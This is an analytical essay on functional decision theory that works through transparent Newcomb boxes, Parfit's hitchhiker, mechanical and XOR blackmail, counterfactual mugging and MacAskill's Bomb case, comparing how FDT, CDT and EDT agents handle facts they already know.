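M(f, E) is the weight that the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent picks the policy f* with the highest sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all histories. When it receives X, it looks up f*(X) and does that, without calculating expected utility again.

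*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their seventh footnote that they prefer a version of FDT in which agents compare policies rather than single actions. They claim this matters in some problems with several agents but not in any of the problems in their paper.

For Drescher's problem, they are right. Fiona has four policies, and we can work out the value of each by setting q to 0 or 1 in the earlier sums:

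| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if box B is full and take it if box B is empty. Equation (4) gives the same two actions when Fiona considers them one at a time.

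A simple change to the problem makes policies matter, even with only one agent. Suppose the predictor fills box B only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind *whatever* she sees. Always taking one box is then worth $990,000, while always taking both is worth $11,000. Taking one box when B is full and both when it is empty is worth only $10,990, because the predictor usually leaves B empty for people who do this.

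Now suppose Fiona sees a full box and considers only her response to "full". If she is certain that she would take both boxes on seeing an empty one, returning "one box" is worth $10,990 and returning "two boxes" is worth $11,000, so she takes both. Her response to "empty" has the same problem, because if she is certain that she would take both from two full boxes, leaving the $1,000 next to an empty box gains her nothing. Each answer is best given the other, but together they lose her $979,000. An agent who chooses a whole policy avoids this loss by changing both answers together.

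But if Fiona follows the best policy and the predictor makes a mistake, she sees $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other, takes the empty box and gets nothing.

Putting all of Fiona's evidence into x removes the question of what belongs in P, but it makes the background model much harder to specify. P then has to be a probability distribution that doesn't rely on any of that evidence. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, describes this as a distribution over world-histories. In a textbook problem, the distribution is given. We assume that the predictor is right 99% of the time and evaluate Fiona's policies from there.

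Suppose we don't stipulate this, and Fiona thinks that her boxes may have been filled by a generous host who fills both boxes for everyone. Taking both is $1,000 better if there is a host, while being disposed to take one box from two full ones is $979,010 better if there is a predictor. She should leave the $1,000 if the probability of a predictor is above 1,000/980,010, or about one in a thousand. An updateless evaluation uses the probability from *before* she looks, even if seeing the full box changes her beliefs. If Fiona was fairly sure that she would take both, a full box is strong evidence for the host, because a predictor would probably have left it empty, so she should now think that there is probably no predictor.

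The moment before Fiona looks is a natural starting point in this example. It is less clear how likely she should consider predictors and generous hosts before she has learned anything at all, and her choice could depend on those probabilities.

### The hitchhiker, the contract and the blindfold

Yudkowsky and Soares's best example of why anyone would want to choose like this is Parfit's hitchhiker, who has to convince the driver that she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. In her place, Carl would not pay after arriving, because paying would gain him nothing further. Eve would not pay either, because she would already know that she was safe, and learning that she was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both behind.

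Yudkowsky and Soares claim that this problem is equivalent to the one with transparent boxes, which we can check by comparing the payoffs. A hitchhiker who is rescued and pays loses $1,000, one who is rescued and refuses loses nothing, and one who is left in the desert loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff doesn't change which option is best, and it gives $1,000,000, $1,001,000 and $1,000. These are the amounts for leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, taking both full boxes, and taking the $1,000 when box B is empty. The only difference is that someone left in the desert has no further choice, whereas someone facing an empty box could leave the $1,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time about both honest and dishonest promises, being someone who pays is better by $979,010 on average, the same as with the boxes.

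Arriving in the city therefore corresponds to seeing the million. If we think the hitchhiker should pay even though she is already safe, we can't say Fiona should take both boxes just because the million is already there.

This only follows if the two agents care about the same things. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that we may want the hitchhiker to pay because she would otherwise betray someone who saved her life. If she feels this way, paying isn't simply a loss of $1,000, and the payoffs no longer match. Schwarz says that if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would design a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to other people. Such an agent could pay the driver out of gratitude and still take both boxes, since she owes the predictor nothing. To use the hitchhiker as an argument for FDT, we have to imagine her as completely ungrateful, and then it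 is not so obvious that she should pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from precommitment. If Carl hears about the game before the predictor makes its forecast, he will want to bind himself to leave the $1,000. A contract that did this would raise his expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so he should be willing to pay up to $979,010 for it. They say that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it should be rational to predictably act as though you had. Fiona gets the benefit of the contract without foreseeing the game or paying for a contract.

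Carl can reply that the contract is worth buying because the predictor will take it into account. But if the boxes are already full and he hasn't signed, leaving the $1,000 gains him nothing. He can consistently think that he should have bound himself and that, since he didn't, he should take the $1,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational plans can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares count it against a theory if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it before the next prediction.

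The two sides might agree on what to do but not on why. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that the reason for acting as one would have committed to act lies outside decision theory, and is something like "cooperating with your past self". On this view, Fiona could admit that, given what she sees, taking both boxes would make her $1,000 richer, and still leave the $1,000 because she owes it to her past self. This reason wouldn't require her to imagine an empty box.

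Their other argument, about the value of information, is that Eve would pay not to see into box B. Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off, since she can always ignore it. If Eve wears a blindfold and the predictor forecasts her blindfolded choice, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see, she expects $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent would pay $979,000 for a blindfold.

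This is an argument against Eve more than Carl, who takes both boxes with or without the blindfold. Eve loses money because the predictor knows how she would react to the contents of the box, whereas the usual argument for the value of information assumes that the world doesn't respond to an agent's being informed. An agent who chooses a policy in advance doesn't have this problem. Such an agent can choose to take one box whatever she sees, so if the predictor responds only to her policy, being able to see can't make her best policy worse.

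### The objection that she can see the money

Schwarz isn't persuaded by any of this. Fiona knows there is a million in the box because she can see it, and he thinks a theory is wrong if it makes this irrelevant. When a commenter pressed him in May 2020, he said that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right in it. He found this plausible in itself and had seen no convincing argument against it.

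His more technical complaint is that, although we normally judge an act by what would happen if we performed it, FDT sometimes judges an act only by situations in which the agent *doesn't* perform it. With a 99% accurate predictor, this is nearly true of taking two full boxes. That option is worth at most $11,000: $10,010 from a 1% chance of actually taking the million and the $1,000, and at most $990 from a 99% chance of taking $1,000 from beside an empty box. If the predictor never made mistakes, the option's value would come entirely from what Fiona does with an empty box, even though the question was what to do with a full one.

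Fiona's defenders can answer that this is the right comparison because she is choosing a response, and a response can matter even if she never carries it out. For example, a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never gets the chance to refuse. Schwarz can agree that the response matters to the driver but deny that the hitchhiker can still choose it for that reason once she has arrived. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what an agent is choosing.

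One of Schwarz's examples depends on how we state the predictor's rule. He imagines an agent looking at an empty box and asks what would happen if she took only that box. He says that by the normal rules of English she would get an empty box, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have to say that she would find a million. Under Drescher's rule, though, FDT recommends taking both boxes when B is empty, because her response to an empty box doesn't affect the forecast. Schwarz doesn't specify what the participant would be looking at when the demon predicts her choice. His example does apply if the predictor requires her to take one box whatever she sees. In that case it is hard to dismiss, since an agent who follows FDT with policies does leave with nothing.

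### Allowing only consistent hypotheticals

We might avoid the dispute by refusing to imagine anything that contradicts what Fiona knows. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) starts from the idea that an agent should consider only hypotheticals that are internally consistent and fit her state of knowledge, and should choose the best of them.

If the predictor is perfect and Fiona sees a million, she will take one box, so there is only one consistent hypothetical. Chris_Leong concludes that it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what she should do. The only available answer is "the only action consistent with the problem statement". The extra term in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula has the same problem if we read it as conditioning. With a perfect predictor, a Fiona whose function returns "two boxes" when she sees a full box never sees one, so she would be conditioning on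 an event with probability zero.

To make this a real question again, Chris_Leong proposes that we erase some of what Fiona knows. We forget what she will decide, so we must also forget that the box is full. Two consistent possibilities remain: she sees a full box and takes it alone, or she sees an empty box and takes both. We also ask how the agent does by the end whatever she saw, not only when she sees a million. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for taking both.

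It is still hard to say what the predictor does, because to decide whether to fill the box, it has to know how Fiona would respond to a full one, even if she would take both and so could never be shown it. Chris_Leong suggests that the predictor simulates her response to an *input* that represents this impossible situation. This is very close to Fiona's own variable, FDT(P, G, full), which has a value whether or not she ever sees a full box. The predictor also doesn't have to run a detailed copy of her, since Chris_Leong notes that it might work out her choice by more general reasoning. So Fiona can't always explain away the visible million by supposing that she may be inside the predictor's simulation.

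Erasing the observation gives the same advice as an updateless evaluation, but we still have to decide which facts to erase, much as we would otherwise have to decide which facts belong in x. Chris_Leong says we should erase whatever is needed to make the alternatives consistent, and that if no erasure can do this, we don't have a decision problem.

With a 99% accurate predictor, Fiona doesn't need to erase any facts. Taking one box and taking both are each consistent with everything she knows, because the predictor may have made a mistake. If she chooses the better option, she takes both boxes and expects $1,001,000. The same is true if the predictor is wrong once in a billion games. Read literally, the proposal therefore favours one box when the predictor is perfect and two when it is even slightly fallible. Fiona could avoid this jump by erasing her observation of the full box in both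 cases, but with a fallible predictor she would need a reason other than consistency to do so.

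## Blackmail, termites and a coin toss: which known facts change and which are set aside

A fact Fiona knows can be missing from her hypotheticals for two reasons. It may *change* because it depends on the output she supposes, like the million in the transparent box. Or it may be independent of that output, like the rain in the umbrella example, in which case she *sets it aside* and uses the probability it has in her background model. This made no difference to whether she took an umbrella, but she can lose a million dollars by setting aside a blackmailer's mistake.

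### The blackmail letter

Yudkowsky and Soares take the case of mechanical blackmail from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent, and publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, sends the agent a letter and publishes the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay.

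Carl and Eve pay, because the program is already running and they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. They got the letter because the blackmailer foresaw this. Fiona refuses. If she sets her function's output for "letter" to "pay", the blackmailer predicts this, and she loses $1,000. If she sets it to "refuse", the blackmailer predicts that too and never starts the program, so the known fact that she received a letter changes and she loses nothing.

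If the blackmailer is infallible, Fiona never actually has to refuse with a letter in her hand. But Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who, with probability 0.0009, wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse is going to pay. Fiona's expected losses are then:

```
"pay":      1 × $1,000              =  $1,000
"refuse":   0.0009 × $1,000,000     =  $900
```

She refuses, because $900 is less than $1,000. The two options are equally good when the error rate is 0.001, or 0.1%, and above that she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays if the chance of error is "0.011%", but this can't be what they meant, because refusing would then cost only $110 and she would have even more reason to refuse. They probably meant a probability of 0.0011, or 0.11%. Refusing then costs $1,100, so she pays.

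Imagine 10,000 people in Fiona's position, with an error rate of 0.09%. If they would all pay, they all get letters and lose $10 million in total. If they would all refuse, about nine get letters and lose $9 million in total. Refusing saves the group $1 million, but each of those nine could have saved $999,000 by paying.

Each of the nine knows that she refuses, so when the letter arrives she can infer that the blackmailer has made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Fiona refuses even though she knows this. Like the rain, the mistake doesn't depend on Fiona's output. She knows it has happened but still counts it as 0.09% likely. So to reach FDT's answer, Fiona has to set the mistake aside as well as let the letter's arrival change.

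If Fiona built the mistake into her background model instead, she would imagine the letter arriving whatever her function returned, and she would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. But if she had expected to pay, she would learn nothing about mistakes from the letter, since she would have received it anyway. She would still put the chance of a mistake at 0.09%, so refusing would look $100 better to her. Fiona therefore has no stable answer if she conditions on the letter before she intervenes, because she should pay if she expects to refuse and refuse if she expects to pay.

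### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

Schwarz makes the demand much smaller. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep it secret if you pay $1, once. He thinks you should obviously pay, and that FDT's reason for refusing is irrelevant, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulates that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. He also stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who follows FDT might get the letter.

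The same calculation works for any demand. Suppose ruin costs h dollars, the blackmailer demands c dollars, and the blackmailer always writes to people who would pay. Fiona then refuses if e, the chance that someone who would refuse gets the letter anyway, is below c/h. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, Fiona refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly writes to fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse.

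In October 2022, a commenter named James accused Schwarz of getting this wrong. James said that when the blackmailer is fallible, an agent following FDT does pay if the demand is small enough, and that how small can be calculated from the theory. He compared demands of $99,000 and $1, each backed by a threat of $100,000 of harm. By the formula above, Fiona refuses the larger demand whenever e is below 99%, but refuses the smaller one only if e is below one in 100,000.

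Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the $1, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but he said it would recommend refusing if the blackmailer were reliable enough, even if not perfectly so. Both were right, since Fiona will pay a small enough demand at any error rate above zero, as James argued, and will refuse any demand above zero if the error rate is low enough. The post now describes the blackmailer as "not infallible, but extremely reliable", but James's quotation of the sentence doesn't include "but extremely reliable". Schwarz may have added those words later, which would explain some of the disagreement.

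In practice, James's point matters more. Nobody blackmailed in real life could be confident that the blackmailer makes this mistake less than once in a million times, so an FDT agent would nearly always pay the dollar. But Schwarz's objection only requires the case to be possible. If Fiona did face such a blackmailer, she would accept certain ruin to save $1, and her defenders have to say that this is rational.

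James also raised the possibility of a blackmailer who sometimes writes to people regardless of what they would do. Fiona refuses blackmail only when refusing makes the letter less likely. If the blackmailer always chose victims at random, the letter would be equally likely to arrive whatever Fiona's function returned. Her response would then affect only how much she loses once it arrives, so she should pay any demand smaller than the threatened harm.

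Schwarz thinks there is another way to design an agent who refuses. If Carl were proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, he would refuse while following CDT, and a blackmailer who knew this would have no reason to write to him. In mechanical blackmail, his pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to him. Fiona would pay a blackmailer who wrote to people at random, but Carl would still refuse and end up worse off, unless we count his satisfaction at not giving in.

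### Termites

In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares also take from the 2015 paper, one known fact depends on the agent's function and another doesn't. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", and means that exactly one of two statements is true. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true:

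- she has no termites, and would pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites, and would not pay on receiving the letter.

The agent receives the letter, which explains all this. Eve pays. Given the letter, paying would mean she has no termites and refusing would mean she has them, so she would much rather learn that she paid. Anyone who knows this about Eve can get money from her by sending her good news. Carl refuses because paying wouldn't get rid of any termites.

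Fiona refuses too. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the sums to the reader. Let p be the prior probability of termites in her background model. If she is someone who pays, she gets the letter only when she has no termites. If she is someone who refuses, she gets it only when she has them. Her expected losses are:

```
"pay":      p × $1,000,000  +  (1 − p) × $1,000
"refuse":   p × $1,000,000
```

Paying costs (1 − p) × $1,000 more on average than refusing. If p is 0.1, she loses an average of $100,900 by paying and $100,000 by refusing.

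Now suppose the letter arrives. Fiona knows that she refuses and that the predictor doesn't make mistakes, so she can be certain that she has termites. But both lines above still use p. The probability that the letter arrives depends on her output. At p = 0.1, it is 0.9 if her output is "pay" and 0.1 if it is "refuse". Her decision doesn't affect whether she has termites, so the probability of termites is the same in both hypotheticals. She sets aside her knowledge that she has them and evaluates both options as if there were still only a 10% chance that her house is infested.

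When Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Fiona would explain her choice afterwards, they have her treat the termites as a fixed fact, which she does not do when choosing. Suppose she has termites and has seen the letter. Asked what would have happened if she had paid, she will say that the predictor would not have sent it. This follows only if she assumes she still has termites in the hypothetical, because with p = 0.1, someone who pays gets the letter 90% of the time.

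We can see how much this matters by trying the other orders of steps from the transparent boxes problem, again with p = 0.1:

| How Fiona treats the letter | Loss from "pay" | Loss from "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't condition on it, as in equation (4) | $100,900 | $100,000 |
| Intervenes, then conditions on it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Conditions on it, then intervenes, having been sure she would refuse | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
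| Conditions on it, then intervenes, having been sure she would pay | $1,000 | $0 |

If Fiona intervenes first and then conditions on the letter, she reasons like Eve and pays. If she conditions first, and was sure she would refuse, she is certain of termites in both hypotheticals. Changing her output to "pay" then only stops the letter from arriving, so she is indifferent. If she had any doubt that she would refuse, she still sees some chance that there are no termites, which makes refusing better. Refusing is never worse, whatever the value of p, so she can safely set the termites aside here.

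Fiona can still act on what she has inferred. Suppose an exterminator charges $500 and would prevent $600,000 of the damage. Fiona now has to choose both whether to pay the blackmailer and whether to call the exterminator. Because she refuses to pay, she gets the letter only when she has termites, so calling the exterminator in response saves her $599,500 with probability 0.1. She calls, even though she never conditions on having termites.

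### A coin that has already landed

In mechanical blackmail and XOR blackmail, Fiona's function affects whether she gets a letter. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the function affects nothing the agent can see. Omega, an honest being who can predict what you would do, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would pay the $100 on tails.

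Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, while someone who would refuse can expect nothing. After the toss, paying only loses you $100. Nesov rules out some easy reasons for paying. You hadn't heard of the game before the coin landed, so you couldn't have signed a contract that would penalise you for refusing. You will never meet Omega again. Even if there are many parallel worlds, the coin landed the same way in almost all of them, so you aren't paying on behalf of another version of yourself who gets the $10,000.

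The coin toss doesn't depend on your decision function, and if the coin lands tails, Omega asks for the money whether or not you would pay. So when you consider refusing, nothing you have observed changes. You have a reason to pay only if you set aside the fact that the coin landed tails and count what would have happened on heads.

The main argument for paying is that you would have wanted to be someone who pays. A commenter under Nesov's post asks us to imagine that the coin lands heads and Omega tells you it would have given you $10,000, but didn't because it worked out that you would have refused to pay the $100. You would certainly wish you were a different sort of person. The commenter adds that if you want to be someone who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens.

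Another commenter replied that this ignores what we know. The coin has landed, the game won't be repeated, and handing over $100 doesn't make you more likely to get $10,000. Carl gives the same answer about the contract he wished he had signed before the predictor filled the boxes.

A third commenter tried to make paying seem more natural. A lottery company comes to your house with its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most of us would probably say you should pay Bob back, because he made a good bet on your behalf. But others in the discussion pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to maintain, and you want him to do things like this again. Bob is also out of pocket, whereas Omega has spent nothing on you and didn't ask you before tossing the coin.

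LessWrong's reference page on the problem mentions Yudkowsky's argument that most people say they would pay if Omega often made such offers. This is not surprising, because people who expect many more offers can expect to profit from being known to pay. We learn little from this about Nesov's case, where Omega makes only one offer.

A symmetrical version gives a better reason to doubt that refusing is rational. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 however the coin lands, rather than losing on one side to gain on the other. Someone who conditions on the coin always keeps the $100, because the prize depends only on what they would have done on the other side, and so they never receive the prize. This doesn't show that we should pay in the original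 case, where someone who sees tails and pays ends up $100 poorer.

### Does equation (4) apply to the coin?

According to *Counterfactual mugging*, an older LessWrong Wiki page, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, while updateless decision theorists pay. The page describes the answer of timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's, as apparently undefined. *Cheating Death in Damascus* traces FDT to both the timeless and updateless theories, so we can't infer FDT's answer from its origins alone.

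Fiona can apply equation (4) in two ways. If she uses "tails" only as the input x, the coin is still 50% likely to land heads in P. Setting her output for "tails" to "pay" then earns her an expected $4,950, compared with nothing for "refuse", so she pays. If she has already updated P on the coin landing tails, she is certain of tails whether she pays or refuses. Paying then costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so she refuses.

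An arrow runs from her function to the contents of the transparent box, but none runs to the coin, so she can't recover the possibility of heads once she has removed it from P. Comparing whole policies doesn't help either, since Omega only asks her for anything on tails. Her decision depends on whether P already includes the result of the toss.

Equation (4) itself doesn't settle this, but Yudkowsky and Soares's sums for the blackmail cases suggest an answer. The table below gives the probabilities that Fiona uses if she treats the coin in the same way:

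| What Fiona knows | Does it depend on her output? | Its probability in her hypotheticals |
|---|---|---|
| She has received the mechanical blackmail letter | Yes | 1 if she pays, 0.0009 if she refuses |
| The blackmailer has made a mistake | No | 0.0009 |
| She has received the termite letter | Yes | 1 − p if she pays, p if she refuses |
| She has termites | No | p |
| The coin landed tails | No | 0.5 |

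If Fiona may assign the blackmailer's mistake a probability of 0.09% when she knows it has happened, it is hard to see why she may not assign the coin's outcome 50%. *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong discussion, opens with a similar argument that since FDT can apparently handle mechanical blackmail with an imperfect predictor, it should also handle counterfactual mugging. A participant relays a supporting comment from Soares, who says that FDT agents refuse blackmail because of what refusing does in the world where nobody blackmailed them, even though their observations rule that world out. On this account, not updating on observations is part of how FDT is supposed to work, and Fiona should pay Omega.

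But Fiona can't set aside everything she has observed without changing the problem. Commenters under Nesov's post imagined another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let u be the probability, before Fiona meets either of them, that she will meet No-mega instead of Omega. Being someone who pays is then worth (1 − u) × $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth u × $10,000. She should pay only if u is below about 0.33. (The commenter who worked this out got 9/29, or about 0.31, because the calculation used a demand of $1,000, not $100.)

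Once Omega appears, Fiona knows that she hasn't met No-mega. If she conditions only on this, she pays. But she learns in the same conversation that the coin landed tails, and neither fact depends on her function. The commenter complained that defenders of paying seem to update on the first fact but not the second. If Fiona updates on neither, she needs to know how likely No-mega was beforehand, and if she updates on both, she should keep the $100.

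Another commenter replied that an updateless agent should do what her earlier self would have committed to doing in this situation. She has no more reason to expect a No-mega who rewards people for refusing than a being who rewards them for paying, so the two roughly cancel out. This seems plausible, but it is a claim about how likely various strange beings are, and Fiona has to build it into P before she can use equation (4).

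### Forgetting only what depends on the choice

*Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, proposes a more limited rule. To intervene on a variable, an agent cuts the arrows into it, forgets the values of everything downstream of it, sets the variable, and works out the consequences. In an ordinary causal model she has nothing to forget, because everything downstream of her action is still in the future. In a model like Fiona's, she may already have observed something downstream of her function's output. The hitchhiker, for instance, has to forget that she has reached the city, which is why she pays the driver.

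If Fiona followed this rule in the blackmail cases, she would forget that she had received a letter and anything she had inferred only from it, such as the blackmailer's mistake or the termites. She would refuse both demands for the same reasons as before. If she had seen the termites herself, she would remember them, because they aren't downstream of her output. She would also remember that Omega's coin landed tails, so under this rule alone she would keep her $100.

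However, *Operationalizing FDT* adds a further restriction, for a different reason. The agent doesn't update on empirical observations at all, because if she takes credit for what several copies of her do and also updates on the evidence that she is one of them, she can count the same consideration twice. The post calls this restriction unfortunate. Under it, she should pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss. But if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd, the post's version of FDT doesn't pay unless we separately add a commitment to ignore what she has learned about mathematics.

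This requires a distinction between working something out and observing it, which the post calls arbitrary and ugly. If Fiona calculates the digit in her head, she keeps the result and refuses to pay. If she reads the same digit off a calculator, she has presumably made an empirical observation, so she sets it aside and pays the $100.

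## The bomb in the box: choosing against a known outcome

So far, Fiona has lost only money by setting aside what she knows. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which doing so would kill her.

He calls the case Bomb. You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and you must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she left that box empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and you know that you will never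 meet another agent or face another choice that anyone has predicted.

The last few conditions rule out the usual reasons for refusing to pay, such as protecting a reputation or deterring future threats. Carl and Eve both pay the $100. MacAskill says FDT recommends taking Left.

### What Fiona calculates

Let B be the loss in dollars that Fiona would find as bad as burning to death, and suppose she always takes Left if there is no bomb in it. If her function returns "Left" when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty, and Fiona pays nothing. If it returns "Right", the predictor almost always puts a bomb in Left, and Fiona pays $100. A trillion trillion is 10^24, so her expected losses are:

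```
"Left":    10^-24 × B
"Right":   (1 − 10^-24) × $100
```

Left is better as long as B is below 10^26 dollars, roughly a trillion years of the world's current economic output. If Fiona instead holds the bomb fixed, Left costs her B and Right costs her $100, so she should take Right if she would rather lose $100 than burn to death, however reliable the predictor was.

The case resembles Schwarz's blackmailer who demands $1, and here too a real Fiona would nearly always pay. If B is $10 billion, she takes Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in a hundred million times. She must also be extremely confident that the game works as described. One commenter under MacAskill's post would take Right because they think it more likely that somebody has misinformed you about the predictor. Suppose that, before seeing anything, Fiona assigned probability s to a murderer who puts a bomb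 in Left whatever she would do and leaves the same note. Taking Left then costs her about s × B, so at that value of B she should pay the $100 if s is above one in a hundred million. MacAskill rules out these doubts by stipulation.

He doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, and Wei Dai points out in a comment that this matters. If the simulation saw no bomb, it would have taken Left for free. Fiona's response to a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, and if she sees one, the predictor must have made a mistake. In this version Fiona pays the $100, and that choice is not in dispute. The sums above and the rest of this discussion assume that the predictor simulated Fiona looking at a bomb and reading the note.

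### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of how much utility each option would give her should take the option that gives her the most. He considers this a constraint on any plausible decision theory, since we don't need expected utility to choose between outcomes we are sure of. Someone might object that a reasonable person is never completely certain there is a bomb in a box. MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever they count as evidence, and that a similar principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

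Fiona can't accept this principle. If she gave the bomb a probability of 1 in both hypotheticals, she would take Right, but by the same reasoning she would take both transparent boxes. Stuart Armstrong objects that under this principle the hitchhiker should also keep her $1,000 once she is in the city.

Vaniver, who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gives another example in the comments. A good predictor offers to bet her $2 against your $1 on a fair coin, and nobody will enforce the bet. If you win, she pays only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Someone who pays their losses makes 50 cents per bet on average. But once you have lost, you know that paying will cost you a dollar, so Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to refuse, and a predictor who knows you would refuse will never pay you when you win.

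These examples show that people who follow Guaranteed Payoffs will sometimes miss out on money. Its supporters can accept this, as causal decision theorists do in Newcomb's problem. But it would be unfair to dismiss the principle as CDT under another name, because Eve satisfies it too.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, is willing to accept a narrower version, which applies only if nothing was uncertain at the start. Bomb did start with uncertainty, because the predictor can make mistakes. If she couldn't, nobody who would take Left could see a bomb there, and MacAskill would be asking about an impossible choice. Demski therefore sees Bomb as a gamble whose result we already know.

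### A gambler who has lost

On this view, someone who would take Left has made a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Demski thinks that if she sees the bomb and complains that taking Left no longer looks rational, she is like a gambler who loses an excellent bet and then calls it foolish. Vaniver compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

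But the gambler put up her money before the dice fell and the passengers couldn't get off the plane, whereas Fiona can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost and can walk away without paying, as in Vaniver's bet, and people who disagree about Bomb will also disagree about whether that gambler should pay. The comparison with a lost bet defends the result, but it doesn't explain why the odds from before Fiona read the note should still decide what she does afterward.

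Demski thinks we haven't properly stated a decision problem until we have said how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge an agent by how well she does across the whole setup. On this view, the bomb identifies which response Fiona is choosing, and it is also one possible outcome in her evaluation, with a weight of one in a trillion trillion.

MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore ordinary evidence. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tried both and preferred hummus. If you choose by your old beliefs, you should order avocado. Demski replies that the best policy, even by your old beliefs, is to order whichever you turn out to like. Fiona treats the rain the same way, and this seems to me to fully answer the sandwich example. But it doesn't show that she should still use her old beliefs when the two methods disagree. As Demski says,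 if MacAskill had told us only that Left is very bad and Right is much less bad, this would be the same problem as Bomb under CDT and EDT, but a completely different one under FDT.

Another commenter suspects that we are bad at thinking about tiny chances of horrible outcomes. The commenter expects that most people wouldn't touch a button that gives them $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though they take far greater risks whenever they cross a road. To avoid this bias, we could replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and make the predictor less reliable. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, "Left" costs Fiona $10 on average and "Right" costs her $99, so she takes Left, as she would at any error rate below 1 in 11. This means that when she sees the fine in the box, she pays $1,000 to avoid paying $100. Her choice is much less horrible than the one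 in Bomb, but Guaranteed Payoffs rules it out for the same reason.

Bentham's Bulldog has an example in which the bad outcome isn't rare at all. Everyone in the world is put to sleep. A predictor then wakes you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. If being awake is worth W to you and losing the leg costs you L, the two dispositions are worth:

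```
"cut":      0.999 × (W − L)
"don't":    0.001 × W
```

Fiona cuts off her leg as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W. She can't blame bad luck, because almost everyone who would cut off a leg wakes up and then has to do it. This is the hitchhiker's problem with a greater loss and no driver to feel grateful to. Fiona's defenders can say that thirty years of life were worth a leg. Bentham's Bulldog answers that she has already had the thirty years, and that cutting off her leg can't make her any more likely to have woken up.

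### "You may be the simulation"

Armstrong defends taking Left in a different way. He argues that if the predictor simulated you reading the note, you are almost certainly the simulation now, and you should take Left so that the real you doesn't find a bomb. If he is right, Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because you don't know what will happen if you take Left. Armstrong does explain how the known fact enters the evaluation. You condition on what you see, but you can no longer infer from seeing a bomb that there is a real one.

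However, the probability that she is the simulation depends on what she would do. The simulation sees a bomb whichever box she would take. If she would take Left, the real agent sees a bomb in only one in 10^24 cases, so an agent who knows this about herself and sees a bomb is almost certainly simulated. If she would take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so her chance of being the simulation is only about 50%.

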